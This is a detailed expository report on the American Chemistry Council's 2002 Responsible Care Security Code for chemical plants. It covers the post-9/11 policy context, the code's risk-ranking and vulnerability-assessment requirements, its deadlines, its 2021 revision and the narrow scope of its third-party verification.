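# The Responsible Care Security Code of 2002: the American Chemistry Council's member-only security rules and their reach

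## The chemical industry's security problem after 9/11 and the code of 2002

The Responsible Care Security Code is a set of security rules that the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the main US trade association of chemical manufacturers, adopted in June 2002. The ACC's members, about 180 companies in late 2001, had to follow it as a condition of membership. It also bound the carriers, warehouses and other supply-chain firms that had joined the ACC's wider safety programme as partners, and a trade association of specialty chemical makers adopted it for its members. Other chemical firms did not have to follow it. Each ACC member ranked its plants by risk, studied how an attacker might strike them, closed the gaps it found and asked outsiders to confirm that the new protections existed. No law required these steps. Federal rules at the time covered chemical accidents in detail but, for most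 plants, did not address deliberate attacks.

### Why chemical plants looked like targets

Chlorine, ammonia and some other bulk chemicals form toxic clouds when they escape, and the wind can carry a cloud into the streets around a plant. In April 2000 the Department of Justice concluded that someone who wanted to kill many people with poison gas would find it easier to rupture a tank near a city than to make and smuggle a weapon. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002), a report on a plant security bill, quotes the department's verdict that the risk of terrorists trying to cause an industrial release was "both real and credible". In at least one case, in 1998 and 1999, domestic terrorists plotted to use a destructive device against a site near Sacramento, California, that held millions of gallons of propane. The industry did not dispute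 this risk. Frederick Webber, the ACC's president, told the *Washington Post* in November 2001 that terrorists "looking for a big bang" would not have to look far.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could quantify the danger using data from a programme it ran to prevent accidents. Under the Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, any site that holds more than a threshold amount of one of 140 listed chemicals (77 toxic, 63 flammable) must assess its hazards, run an accident prevention programme and prepare an emergency response. The site must describe these measures in a risk management plan (RMP) and send it to EPA. The first plans were due in June 1999, and about 15,000 sites had to file them in the early 2000s. These RMP facilities included farm suppliers with ammonia tanks, waterworks that disinfect with chlorine, refrigerated warehouses and refineries. Chemical manufacturing accounted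 for only 18 percent of the industrial processes under the programme.

Every plan includes an estimate of how many people live within range of a worst-case toxic release, and the totals became the most quoted figures in the debate. *Homeland Security* (2003), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives EPA's totals. More than a million people lived within range at 123 sites, between 100,000 and a million at about 600 more, and between 10,000 and 100,000 at about 2,300.

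These figures count the people who live within possible reach of a toxic release and are not casualty estimates. To produce one, a site operator assumes that the vessel or pipe holding the most of a toxic chemical loses its contents, estimates how far the gas would travel before it thinned to a relatively harmless level, draws a circle of that radius around the plant and counts the residents inside. EPA and the Department of Homeland Security both hold that the result overstates the harm. A real cloud would cover only a fraction of the circle. As the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes in a later update of the same data, the weather would determine where the gas went and therefore whom it reached. The calculation also leaves out any active safeguards a plant may have that could shrink or slow a release.

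GAO noted that the official worst-case figures could also be too low at some sites. The rule requires operators to model the loss of only one vessel, because accidents rarely empty several at once, but an attacker could breach several tanks together. The figures are therefore better evidence of where a release would matter most than of how many people it would hurt.

They also do not show how likely an attack was. In *Terrorism. Industry prevention and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a lecture she gave as a member of the ACC's staff, Marybeth Kelliher (2002) reported that intelligence agencies, law enforcement and independent analysts such as the Brookings Institution all put the risk to the industry very low. GAO cited a 2002 Brookings report that ranked an attack on toxic chemical plants behind only biological and atomic attacks in possible deaths. These judgements are compatible, since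 the first concerns probability and the second scale, but each side of the argument tended to cite the one that suited it.

There was little evidence on how well chemical plants guarded themselves. In 1999 the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry rated security at the plants it studied as fair to very poor. In his written testimony to the Senate in November 2001, *Statement of Frederick L. Webber*, Webber objected that the agency had sampled only two plant communities and so gave an inaccurate picture of the industry. The Justice Department visited 11 plants, mostly before September 2001, and found their security comparable to that at other industrial sites, which is a low standard for sites that hold large amounts of chlorine. Nobody had carried out a national survey. Congress had ordered one from the Justice Department in 1999, with a final report due in August 2002,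 but the department missed the deadline.

### Accident law without security law

In early 2002, the owner of an RMP facility had to prevent leaks, train staff and plan for emergencies with the local fire service. Some of this would also help in an attack. A plant that cuts its stock of a toxic gas to fall below the RMP threshold becomes a poorer target, and a rehearsed evacuation works whatever the cause of the leak. But no federal law explicitly required chemical plants to assess how someone might deliberately cause a release, or to guard against it.

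The exceptions were narrow. Hazardous waste rules called for warning signs and either round-the-clock surveillance or a barrier with controlled gates, but they applied to only about 21 percent of RMP facilities, and EPA regarded them as a defence against trespassers and wanderers. Drug enforcement rules on storing chemicals used to make narcotics applied to 62 of the 15,000 RMP facilities. In 2002 Congress told community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerability to terrorists, a requirement that covered about 2,000 RMP facilities. Late that year it also passed a maritime security law that would cover some plants in ports. Commercial nuclear power stations, by contrast, already had to maintain physical barriers and a trained guard force and run simulated attacks.

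EPA thought it might be able to fill the gap without a new statute. The Clean Air Act defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission, and a release that terrorists cause is arguably unanticipated from the owner's point of view. On that reading, EPA could have required vulnerability assessments in every risk management plan. But an attack is intentional, which is hard to reconcile with the word "accidental". The Act also ties the owner's general duty of safety to a similar duty in workplace law, which the Department of Labor did not believe extended to terrorism. The Justice Department worried that the Act gave too little protection against disclosure of documents describing a plant's weak points. GAO judged EPA's reading reasonable but open to challenge. EPA expected lawsuits, decided not to use the Act, and looked to Congress for a specific law.

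### Responsible Care

The ACC already had a system for making rules for its members, which it had built after an earlier disaster. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing more than 2,000 people and injuring hundreds of thousands. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which set up local emergency planning committees and made companies report the hazardous chemicals they stored. It then passed the Clean Air Act amendments that produced the RMP programme.

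In 1985, before Congress acted, the trade association, then named the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme under which plants prepared emergency plans, rehearsed them and talked to their neighbours. Webber told the Senate that the 1986 Act derived largely from this programme. That is the association's own account of its influence, but it shows that its leaders believed Congress might adopt something like a sensible voluntary scheme if the industry wrote one early.

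In 1988 the association folded the programme into a larger one, Responsible Care, and made adherence a condition of membership. By 2001 Responsible Care had six codes of management practice, covering community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employee health and safety, and product stewardship (the care of a product through its whole life). Each described the management systems a company should have and largely let the company decide how to build them. The process safety code, for instance, aimed to prevent fires, explosions and leaks through the design, operation and maintenance of plants. None of the six was devoted to security.

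Jennifer Nash, who has studied the codes that trade associations impose on their own members across US industries, finds them only where the public and government see an industry as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. In her account, public distrust drove chemical manufacturers to adopt Responsible Care. In the months after September 2001, the public had a new reason to be uneasy about chemical plants.

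### From guidelines to a binding code

Industry experts had spent about a year writing security guidelines for plant managers before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They then revised their draft, and in October the ACC published *Site Security Guidelines for the U.S. Chemical Industry* with the Chlorine Institute and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), which represents mostly smaller makers of specialty chemicals. Guidelines on transport followed on 9 November. Both documents offered suggestions that managers could tailor to their sites. The ACC sent the first beyond its own membership, to 20 state industry councils and the 20,000 companies registered with its emergency hotline, but nobody had to follow it.

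Meanwhile, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey had introduced a bill, S. 1602, on 31 October. It would have EPA and the Justice Department identify high-priority combinations of sites and chemicals and, over about two years, write binding rules for them. Those rules could push companies to hold smaller stocks of dangerous substances or change their processes. A Senate subcommittee heard witnesses on 14 November. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Chemical Security Act, S. 1602* (2003), records the debate over an industry code versus a law before the code existed. Corzine, who had come to politics from the securities business, said that self-regulation and outside regulation could work together in the chemical industry, as they could in securities. He worried about the industry's "lowest common denominator", the firm that lets the bottom line get in the way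 of doing the right thing.

Webber said that the goal was easy to support but the bill was the wrong vehicle. In his view it prescribed a cure before anyone had made a diagnosis, and Congress should first pay for the Justice Department to finish its study. His written testimony asked for several other things:

- a formal channel through which the government would share intelligence on threats, with exemptions from antitrust and freedom of information laws so that companies could share information in return
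- federal money for rail security and for struggling local emergency committees
- rules, if there had to be rules, that set out what a plant must achieve and left the means to the company

He also objected that the bill seemed to make it a crime to be the victim of a crime, since an owner might be liable for a release that a terrorist caused. Corzine replied that an owner would be liable only if he had ignored a problem that regulators had identified.

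The hearing also showed that the ACC had access to the government that other witnesses lacked. Webber confirmed that he had met the EPA administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, several times about security, and that she expected the ACC to issue guidelines for the whole chemical industry, not only its members. The witnesses from two advocacy groups and the head of New Jersey's environment department said that nobody had invited them to such meetings. Webber conceded that many chemical companies were not represented at the table and that everyone was concerned about them. He offered the Senate guidelines and outreach but did not mention a new binding code.

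That changed within weeks. In January 2002 the board set its staff to work on one, and in early February the trade press carried the announcement. As ISHN's *Chemical companies to boost security* (2002) reported, the ACC had made better security programmes mandatory for members and would add a security code to Responsible Care by June. In April Webber signed an agreement with the FBI's infrastructure protection centre in support of a new channel for exchanging threat information, close to what he had asked of Congress. On 5 June 2002 the board adopted the code, a set of 13 management practices. (Kelliher dates the vote to 4 June.)

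Companies did much of the drafting. The American Chemistry Council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care Security Code of Management Practices* (2002), published in July, credits experts from member companies with the tool for ranking plants and acknowledges SOCMA's contribution to the guide. The approved methods for studying a plant's weaknesses came from Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a body of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. According to Bulk Transporter's *Enhanced security activities mandatory for ACC members* (2002), the industry had also consulted or worked with the White House Office of Homeland Security, EPA, the FBI, the Defense Department, the Coast Guard and state and local authorities since the attacks. Martin Durbin, the ACC's head of security, adds emergency services and the panels of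 local residents that many plants maintain to this list in his Senate committee testimony, *Testimony of Martin J. Durbin* (2005). These are the ACC's descriptions of its own consultations, and they do not show how much anyone outside the industry changed the text.

The stated purpose was to protect people, property, products and information along the whole chain from supplier to customer. The guide also appealed to self-interest, warning that a serious incident could stop production, bring lawsuits costing millions and ruin a company's name. Kelliher was franker about politics, calling the threat of overreaction by government, and even by the public, "very real" and noting that members of Congress had introduced more than 100 homeland security bills since the attacks. She expected the code to raise public confidence. Heading off a law seems not to have been the ACC's only motive, since by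 2005 Durbin was asking Congress for national standards with federal inspection and enforcement, along with credit for the more than $2 billion that members had by then spent on security. Still, a working code put the association in a far better position to argue about what any law should contain.

On 25 July 2002 the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works approved an amended version of S. 1602, a chemical security bill, by 19 votes to none. In its report, the committee credited the ACC with making security a condition of membership but noted that the ACC's measures were not enforceable. Under the bill, a company that had already assessed its plants could submit that work early for federal approval. EPA could draw on the ACC's programme in writing its rules, but could not exempt a plant from the law because its owner took part in the programme. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma explained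 that he had voted yes because he expected major improvements, and listed many objections. The bill did not become law, and Congress did not give the chemical sector a security statute of its own until 2006.

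## What the code required: ranking plants, assessing vulnerabilities and fixing them

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Security Code of Management Practices* is only a few pages long. Its main requirement is that every member operate a risk-based security management system for its people, property, products, processes and information. It then lists thirteen management practices, each with a short explanation. The Council's implementation guide gave plant managers the method for ranking plants, the accepted ways of studying them and the deadlines. Most of the guide's roughly 300 pages reproduce sample policies, many of them from chemical companies.

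The code was written to cover a product from design to disposal, but the guide dealt only with US sites where companies make, process, store or handle chemicals. It left out offices and transport beyond the plant fence. The ACC promised separate guidance on distribution and computer security for later in 2002, so at first the exact duties applied to fixed plants.

### Thirteen practices, three with their own timetable

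The practices fall into six groups. The numbers are the code's own.

| Purpose | Practices | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and closing weaknesses | 2 (analysis of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences), 3 (security measures) | Rank its plants, study them by an accepted method, and put in measures "commensurate with risks" |
| Checking | 10 (audits), 11 (third-party verification) | Audit its own programme; have outsiders confirm the physical measures |
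| Running the programme | 1 (leadership), 5 (documentation), 12 (management of change), 13 (continuous improvement) | Publish policies, supply staff and money, keep records, reconsider security when people or processes change |
| People inside and outside | 6 (training and drills), 7 (communication) | Train staff and contractors; talk to neighbours, customers and police while guarding sensitive information |
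| Response | 8 (threats), 9 (incidents) | Evaluate and report threats; investigate incidents and correct what went wrong |
| Information | 4 (information and cyber security) | Recognise that protecting information systems is critical |

Practices 2, 3 and 11 required companies to assess their plants' vulnerabilities, put in the security measures they had chosen and have outsiders confirm those measures were in place. The deadlines depended on each plant's risk, and a company could tell whether it had met them. The other ten practices had to be in place by 30 June 2005, but most of them describe an aim. Companies had to audit themselves "periodically", with no interval stated, and report threats "as appropriate".

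Practice 4 was the loosest because, read literally, it only required a company to recognise something, not to act. Its explanatory paragraph did tell companies to apply the whole code to their computers, but the guide's chapter on this practice was still being developed. As a result, according to *Screening Facilities for Cyber Security Risk Analysis* (Baybutt, 2003), the first round of assessments concentrated on physical protection and personnel and usually did not address cyber security explicitly, although computers control many of the processes that hold dangerous chemicals.

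The third practice, on security measures, required companies to take into account "inherently safer approaches to process design", which means changing a process or a chemical so that there is less to release. The guide's opening list repeats that wording. In the chapter on the practice, however, the formal statement refers instead to process design and material substitution, and the original phrase appears only in the explanation below it. The change probably mattered little, because both versions required companies only to take the option into account, so a company that looked at a safer chemical and rejected it had complied.

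The board expected every member to rank its plants, assess their vulnerabilities and meet the timetable. The guide's many suggestions added no duties. The ACC offered them to "stimulate thinking" and denied that they set a standard, a legal obligation or even a preferred option.

### Scoring a plant

Companies could not study all their plants at once, so the ACC had them score each plant and begin with the riskiest. The scoring applied to RMP facilities (sites that had to file accident plans with EPA) that had a process in EPA's Program 2 or 3. Program 1, the least strict of EPA's three categories, is for processes whose worst-case release would not reach any place the public uses.

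For each process, the company imagined the worst thing an attacker could bring about and rated it from 1 to 4 on three factors:

- Difficulty of attack. The number rises as the attack gets easier, from 1 for one that would take a trained and coordinated team to 4 for one within the reach of a single person. As Baybutt points out, the factor really measures ease.
- Severity, which depends on how many people live within range of the release. Companies took the figure from the methods they already used for their EPA plans.
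- Attractiveness of the target. A score of 1 means that an attack would draw only limited local concern, 2 that it could disrupt the local economy or force evacuations, and 3 that the effects would be regional. A plant scored 4 if its loss could hurt the national economy or if it stood beside a major landmark.

The severity scale has two versions, because a fire or explosion usually reaches fewer people than a toxic cloud. A toxic release scores 1 if up to 1,000 people live in range, 2 if up to 10,000 do, 3 if up to 100,000 do, and 4, the top score, above that. The thresholds for a flammable release are one-tenth as high.

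The company then added the three ratings to get the Security Risk Index for the process:

Security Risk Index = difficulty + severity + attractiveness

The index runs from 3 to 12, and a plant's score is the highest among its processes. According to Baybutt, plants that scored 10 to 12 went into Tier 1 of the ACC's scheme, those that scored 7 to 9 into Tier 2, those that scored 4 to 6 into Tier 3, and those that scored 3 into Tier 4.

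The guide works through an imaginary plant with four processes.

| Process | Difficulty | Severity | Attractiveness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable chemical in a tank in an unsecured area | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Toxic chemical in a storage sphere in a highly secured area | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Highly toxic chemical in a tank | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Another highly toxic chemical, rated easiest to attack | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

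The highest total is 11, so the plant belongs in Tier 1. Without its last process, it would score 8, fall into Tier 2 and have six more months to finish its assessment.

### What the sum hides

The flammable tank and the toxic sphere tie at 7, though the sphere threatens at least a hundred times as many people. A severity of 2 for a flammable chemical means between 100 and 1,000 people in range, while a severity of 4 for a toxic one means at least 100,000. The sphere's strong protection offsets the whole difference in the scoring.

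Baybutt defends the scheme as a quick substitute for calculating risk, which is the severity of an event multiplied by the likelihood of an attack and by the likelihood that the attack succeeds. Adding scores can substitute for multiplying only if a point represents the same multiple on every scale, as with logarithms. On the severity scale, each point represents a factor of ten. The tank and the sphere are equally attractive targets, so their tie reflects equal risk only if an attack on the tank is about a hundred times as likely to succeed as one on the sphere. The difficulty scale consists of verbal descriptions, and the ACC did not calibrate them this way.

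The severity score also reaches its maximum at 100,000 people, so a plant with that many people in range of a toxic cloud scores the same as one of the 123 sites with more than a million. Suppose the loss of such a plant would disrupt only the local economy, giving it an attractiveness score of 2. Its severity and attractiveness scores then add up to 6, and it reaches Tier 1 only if its difficulty score is 4, meaning one person could carry out the attack. If it is any better protected, it falls into Tier 2.

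These flaws matter less than they would in a safety standard, because the ACC intended the index mainly to set the order of the assessments. It makes some sense for plants that are already hard to attack to go later. A plant placed too low within the top three tiers lost six months or a year, but it still had to do a full assessment. Wrongly placing a plant in Tier 4 was more serious, because a lighter assessment sufficed there and nobody outside the company had to confirm the improvements.

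The ACC required companies to reconsider by September 2002 whether any of their Tier 4 sites, most of which had no Program 2 or 3 process, belonged in a higher tier. Companies looked at whether someone might steal chemicals to make weapons or illegal drugs, what people and buildings were nearby, and whether an attacker might strike several pieces of equipment at once. The last factor addresses GAO's concern that EPA's worst case assumes the loss of a single vessel, but the guide includes it only for Tier 4 sites, not in the scoring of the larger RMP plants. Companies could rely on "good engineering judgment" instead of modeling how a gas would spread.

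Companies also adapted the scheme. Turner (2005), in *Testimony of Beth Turner*, describes how it worked at DuPont, where Turner directed plant security after co-leading the team that wrote the code. DuPont sorted its US sites into two groups. About a third went into the higher one, and the rest had no potential for an off-site release or for theft of materials. Only two-thirds of the higher group were RMP facilities, so a company that looked beyond EPA's list could find many more sites of concern.

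### The vulnerability assessment

A company ranked its plants to decide where to start. In the vulnerability assessment that followed, a team worked out how someone might attack the site, what would happen if they succeeded and which protections were missing. The ACC accepted the Sandia National Laboratories method, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) method, or another that CCPS judged equivalent.

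According to GAO, the Sandia and CCPS methods follow the same basic steps. The team first examines the chemicals on site, the existing safety and security features, and the plant's appeal as a target. It then works through imagined attacks to find the plant's weaknesses. Finally, it chooses layers of protection for the weakest areas, so that guards detect intruders early, barriers slow them down and other safeguards limit the damage.

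The Sandia method is easier to follow in detail because the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, published an overview of it, *A Method to Assess the Vulnerability of U.S. Chemical Facilities* (2002). The method has 12 steps, from deciding whether a site needs an assessment to writing the final report. In between, the team describes the site, grades how bad each unwanted event would be, and writes a description of the kind of attacker the plant should expect, which security specialists call the design basis threat. The team then walks the site, picks the scenario in which the plant is weakest, and judges how well the existing protection would work.

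Sandia's analysts combined scores using matrices rather than adding them, with 1 as the worst level. One matrix combines the likelihood of an attack with its severity. For example, a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3 give a combined level of 3. A second matrix combines that level with the attacker's chance of success to give the risk level. If the risk level is 1, 2 or 3, the team recommends improvements, re-estimates the risk and repeats the process until the level is acceptable.

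The improvements could include stronger doors, better alarms, smaller stocks of the chemical or tighter control of computers. They should also be balanced, since according to the overview it is pointless to fit a costly vault door to a flimsy wall.

This method is more rigorous than the index, but it leaves several decisions to the plant. The team adapts the severity table to its own site and chooses the level above which a case deserves further study. The end point is also unclear, since the overview says to reduce a risk level of 3 and then suggests that 3 may be acceptable. The threat description depends on information that companies often lacked. Industry officials told GAO that they received too little specific intelligence and often heard from several agencies at once.

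The CCPS method also starts with all of a company's sites. The published version, *Guidelines for Analyzing and Managing the Security Vulnerabilities of Fixed Chemical Sites*, from CCPS's parent body, the chemical engineers' institute AIChE, covers screening companies and sites, assessing vulnerabilities, and planning and tracking the resulting work. A company that wanted to use its own method first compared it with the CCPS criteria, then paid CCPS a small fee to review it. One criterion, reprinted in CCPS's correction sheet, *GL for SVA Errata*, is that the method identifies all the critical chemicals and assets at a site.

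CCPS had approved three company methods by July 2002, and GAO counted about half a dozen by March 2003. A later list, AIChE's *Security Vulnerability Analysis*, last updated in 2020, has nine company methods, from firms such as BASF, Bayer and ExxonMobil. It also includes public methods for oil refineries, paint makers and the specialty chemical firms in SOCMA, which designed its version for smaller plants that make many products in batches.

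The guide reprints one unnamed company's approved method, which shows how much the assessments depended on judgement. A team of five to eight people with experience in engineering, operations, security and risk analysis brainstormed possible attacks. They rated each for likelihood and severity, proposed countermeasures with their costs, and then rated the risk again. CCPS approved only the method, and the code did not require anyone outside the company to judge the quality of a particular assessment.

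Tier 4 sites needed only a "modified" assessment. DuPont assessed its lower-priority sites too, and made improvements there.

### Improvements and deadlines

Once it had its assessment, a company had 12 months to put the resulting measures in place. The timetable ran as follows.

| Tier | Finish assessment by | Put improvements in place by | Have outsiders confirm them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 December 2002 | 31 December 2003 | 31 March 2003 as printed; should be 2004 |
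| 2 | 30 June 2003 | 30 June 2004 | 30 September 2004 |
| 3 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | 31 March 2005 |
| 4 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | Not required |

The printed Tier 1 date for outside confirmation must be a mistake, because it falls nine months before the improvements were due. Elsewhere the guide allows companies three months after the improvement deadline, which would make the date 31 March 2004 and match the pattern for Tiers 2 and 3.

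The schedule was fast for a voluntary scheme, giving a Tier 1 plant less than seven months from the board's vote to finish its assessment. GAO found that managers at the ACC plants it visited had already put up fences, upgraded cameras, added guards, inspected more vehicles and restricted access to key areas without waiting for their assessments. This is weak evidence about the membership as a whole, because GAO gave the ACC a list of 27 plants and the ACC identified eight that were willing to take visitors.

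DuPont's account shows the range of measures a large company could choose. It installed turnstiles, crash gates, video surveillance and intrusion alarms, hired more security officers, cut vehicle traffic on its sites and checked the criminal records of employees and contractors. It also assessed the computers that ran its critical processes and put firewalls around them, which many companies had not yet considered. DuPont finished the upgrades at its high-priority US sites, and had outsiders confirm them, 9 to 12 months ahead of the ACC's deadlines. DuPont was not a typical member, since its security director helped write the code, and the code did not require less willing members to match its measures.

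### A process without a minimum

The code prescribed the steps a company had to take but left the resulting level of security to the company. It did not specify the height of fences, the number of guards or the kind of intruder a plant had to be able to stop.

The ACC's main argument for this was that plants differ. The guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all approach" to assessing or securing a plant. It gives the example of a powdered polymer suspended in liquid, which is an unlikely target even in large quantities, so money spent protecting it from terrorists would be wasted. The association later made the same argument to Congress. ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* reports the ACC's view that any federal system should require measures in proportion to each plant's risk.

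Cost was also a factor, as industry officials told GAO that preparing for the most extreme attacks would be prohibitively expensive. Beyond some point, each extra barrier adds cost but little protection. Differences in security between plants may also help defenders, since an attacker who has studied one plant learns less about the next. The ACC wrote the code in about five months, and agreeing on common minimum standards for every kind of chemical plant would probably have taken much longer.

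Critics thought the code was too weak to count as a standard. In *Testimony of Carol Andress* (2005), Andress told the Senate on behalf of the advocacy group Environmental Defense that the code consisted of "vague guidelines, not prescriptive standards". She quoted Sal DePasquale, who had helped develop the ACC's programme and had worked for the paper and chemicals company Georgia-Pacific. He had told a House committee that the programme was "smoke and mirrors" because members had to analyse their vulnerabilities but did not have to act on them or meet any minimum standard of defence.

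DePasquale was wrong on one point, because the third practice required companies to put in measures in response to what they found, and the timetable set a date for doing so. But the code set no minimum level of protection, which weakened the duty to act, because each company decided what its assessment called for. Turner, another insider, told the Senate that the code had "raised the bar by setting high standards". That may be a fair description of what DuPont and other committed members did with the code, but not of what its text required.

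The ACC's code let companies choose their security measures but did not state what those measures had to achieve. A performance standard states the result a plant must achieve, such as detecting an intruder and delaying him until the police arrive, and lets the company decide how. Such a standard would have given the code a minimum without detailed prescriptions. Webber had asked in 2001 that any federal rules take this form. According to EHS Today's *At Senate Hearing, Chemical Industry Supports Security Rules*, the industry's trade associations were still asking in 2005 for federal standards that were "risk-based and performance-oriented".

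Much of this depended on who defined the threat, and under the Security Code each company did so for itself, often with little intelligence to go on. Two plants with the same chemicals and the same number of neighbours could plan for different attackers, install different protections and both comply. At nuclear power stations, a federal regulator defined the threat that operators had to be able to defeat. Andress made this comparison, arguing that nobody would let nuclear plants or airports follow their own standards.

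### The 2021 revision

The code called for a reassessment within two years, and Turner co-led the team that carried it out in 2004. But according to BIC Magazine's *ACC's revised codes move process safety to the next level*, the American Chemistry Council (ACC) did not update the code until a strategic review in 2021 led it to revise all its codes. The new version put more weight on cyber security and on its links with physical protection and plant operating systems.

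The American Chemistry Council's *Security Code* (2024), a one-page summary, lists ten practices instead of the original 13. It no longer has separate practices for cyber security and communication, and contact between companies and the police is now part of crisis planning. Companies must have processes to detect, deter, delay and respond to threats, which is closer to the wording of the Sandia method.

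The largest change is in how companies check their security. The 2002 code had one practice for a company's own audits, which had to establish that its security programmes existed and worked, and another for confirmation by outsiders. The revision has a single practice, under which a company verifies that its systems are effective "through testing, auditing, third-party review, or other means". That wording makes outside review optional. Members must still carry out full vulnerability assessments by expert-approved methods and make improvements on a strict timetable. Their security measures must still be "commensurate with risk", and each company still decides what that means.

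## Third-party verification: what outsiders checked and what they did not

Outside review was compulsory under the 2002 Security Code, the first Responsible Care code to use it. The 2021 revision made it optional. The eleventh practice of the 2002 code required companies to have independent third parties confirm that the companies had put in place "the physical site security measures to which they have committed". The ACC said that people with a stake in the industry, whom it met while writing the code, consistently told it that such a check would matter to the credibility of any security programme.

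Verification in this sense is narrow, and it is easy to confuse with other checks that were in use at the time.

| Check | Who carries it out | What they look at | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit (practice 10) | The company | Whether its whole security programme exists and works | "Periodically" |
| Verification (practice 11) | An outsider whom the company picks | Whether the physical measures the company chose are there | Once |
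| Certification, which the ACC phased in later | An accredited auditor | Whether the company's management system meets a written specification | Repeatedly |
| Government inspection, such as the Coast Guard's at port sites | An official with legal powers | Whether the site follows a security plan that the agency has approved | Every year |

The Coast Guard's inspections went further than verification under the Security Code, which did not require verifiers to approve security plans or make return visits. GAO reported in January 2006 that the Coast Guard had approved the security plans of 238 chemical sites on waterways, had visited all of them to check compliance, and planned to return annually.

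The self-audit was much broader than verification, but it relied on insiders. In its advice on continuous improvement, the American Chemistry Council suggested that a company ask itself "Did you do what you said you were going to do?" and "Was what you did effective in addressing security issues?" A verifier answered only the first question, and only for physical measures, while the company answered the second on its own.

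### The rules

The ACC set out the rules in four pages of its July 2002 guide. They applied to plants in Tiers 1 to 3, where a release, a theft of chemicals or a contaminated product could harm people off-site. Tier 4 plants, from which the ACC expected no such harm, were exempt. Offices were usually exempt too, unless the company used a distributed control system, in which networked computers run a plant's processes.

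Each plant needed verification only once. Security measures that a company added afterwards did not need it, and nobody had to return to see whether the original cameras still worked. (The chemical distributors' association, by contrast, required an outside check every three years.)

The verifier looked at fences, cameras, gates and similar hardware. A company could also ask the verifier to confirm physical procedures, such as visitor escorts, badge rules, key control or package searches. The verifier did not have to check computer security, the supply chain or changes to the manufacturing process. Companies checked these through their own audits.

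Verifiers also did not judge the company's choice of security measures. The ACC said the code "does not contemplate verifiers independently assessing" which measures a plant could or should adopt.

Each company chose its own verifier and could use the same one for all its plants or a different one for each. The ACC suggested firefighters, police, state emergency planners, other security officials, consultants and insurance auditors, and added that members of a plant's panel of local residents might join them. It advised companies to consider a candidate's expertise, reputation and ability to keep secrets, and to be "very cautious" about anyone they already paid for other services. These were only recommendations, and who counted as credible was "a company decision".

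The verifier did not have to sign anything. The company recorded who had come, when, and, in general terms, what they had concluded, and its representatives signed the progress reports to the ACC. The guide reprints about thirty pages of sample documents to help companies audit themselves, but none for verification, which was too new for any to exist.

The ACC strongly encouraged companies to ask their verifiers for recommendations while still choosing security measures. A fire chief who joined early could therefore influence the plan. But the ACC ruled out giving verifiers any decision-making or review power, so a company could disregard their advice.

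### Eight improvements, three commitments

Suppose a Tier 2 plant keeps chlorine in a large tank, and its vulnerability assessment lists eight possible improvements. The company decides that three are enough for the plant's level of risk.

| Possible improvement | Does the company commit to it? | Does the verifier check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fence around the site | Yes | Yes |
| Cameras along the fence | Yes | Yes |
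| New vehicle gate | Yes | Yes |
| Barriers around the tank | No | No |
| Alarm on the tank enclosure | No | No |
| Stronger door on the pump house | No | No |
| Smaller stock of chlorine | No | No, and the code would not require it even if the company had chosen this |
| Firewall for the control computers | No | No, and the code would not require it even if the company had chosen this |

A captain from the town's fire department walks around the plant and sees the fence, cameras and gate. The company records the captain's name, the date and the result, and the plant has passed. The ACC's rules did not require the company to show the captain the assessment, so the captain may never learn that it listed eight items.

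One slightly stricter sentence in the guide has verifiers confirm the measures that a company "determined were advisable" during its assessment. On that reading, a company that called all six physical measures advisable and built three would fail. But the company decides what is advisable, so it can still pass by describing the other three as options it considered and rejected.

The check was still useful. If the company had built the fence and gate but never bought the cameras, the captain would probably have noticed. Budgets can shrink in the 12 months between an assessment and the deadline for improvements, and a promised outside visit makes it harder to drop an item quietly.

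Verification worked least well for companies that made their plants less dangerous. A company that halved its chlorine stock and built nothing might have protected its neighbours better than any fence could, but the verifier would have had nothing to confirm. In June 2005 Durbin, the ACC's head of security, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that GAO had visited ten member plants and found that seven had changed their processes as part of their security improvements. At those seven, verifiers did not have to check some of the security work.

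By the time of that hearing the last deadline for verification had passed, and Durbin testified that almost all of the ACC's plants had completed it. SOCMA, the specialty chemical makers' association, reported that 98 percent of its member companies had done so by September 2005. Shortly afterwards it replaced the code with its own programme, which required outside verification only at RMP facilities. For both figures, the verifier reported to the company, the company to its association, and the association to Congress or GAO.

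### GAO's objection

GAO raised the main objection in March 2003, before verification was due at any plant. The code did not require outsiders to verify that a company had done its assessment properly or that its measures adequately addressed the risks. The ACC did not evaluate whether its members' measures were adequate either.

GAO's objection covers two separate failures, and the fire captain would pass the invented plant in either case. The assessment team might never have considered that someone could reach the tank from the river, which would make the assessment unsound and could put every measure based on it in the wrong place. Or the team might have identified the river route, but the managers then decided that a higher fence on the road side would do, so the measures would be inadequate even though the assessment was sound.

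GAO repeated the point in its April 2005 Senate testimony, which exists in two versions with different summaries. In the copy on the Senate committee's website, GAO wrote that about 1,100 facilities "submit to an independent audit of their security programs and processes", but that the audit does not cover the adequacy of their efforts. In its own text version, GAO wrote that they undergo "a third party verification that the facilities implemented the identified physical security enhancements".

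The two summaries describe different checks. Certification, which the ACC had only recently begun to require, involves an audit of programmes and processes. The Security Code had required verification of physical enhancements since 2002. The main text, which is almost the same in both versions, describes the two checks separately and correctly. The Senate summary correctly reports that nobody judged whether the measures were good enough, but it attaches this limit to the wrong check. The other summary describes the right check but omits the limit.

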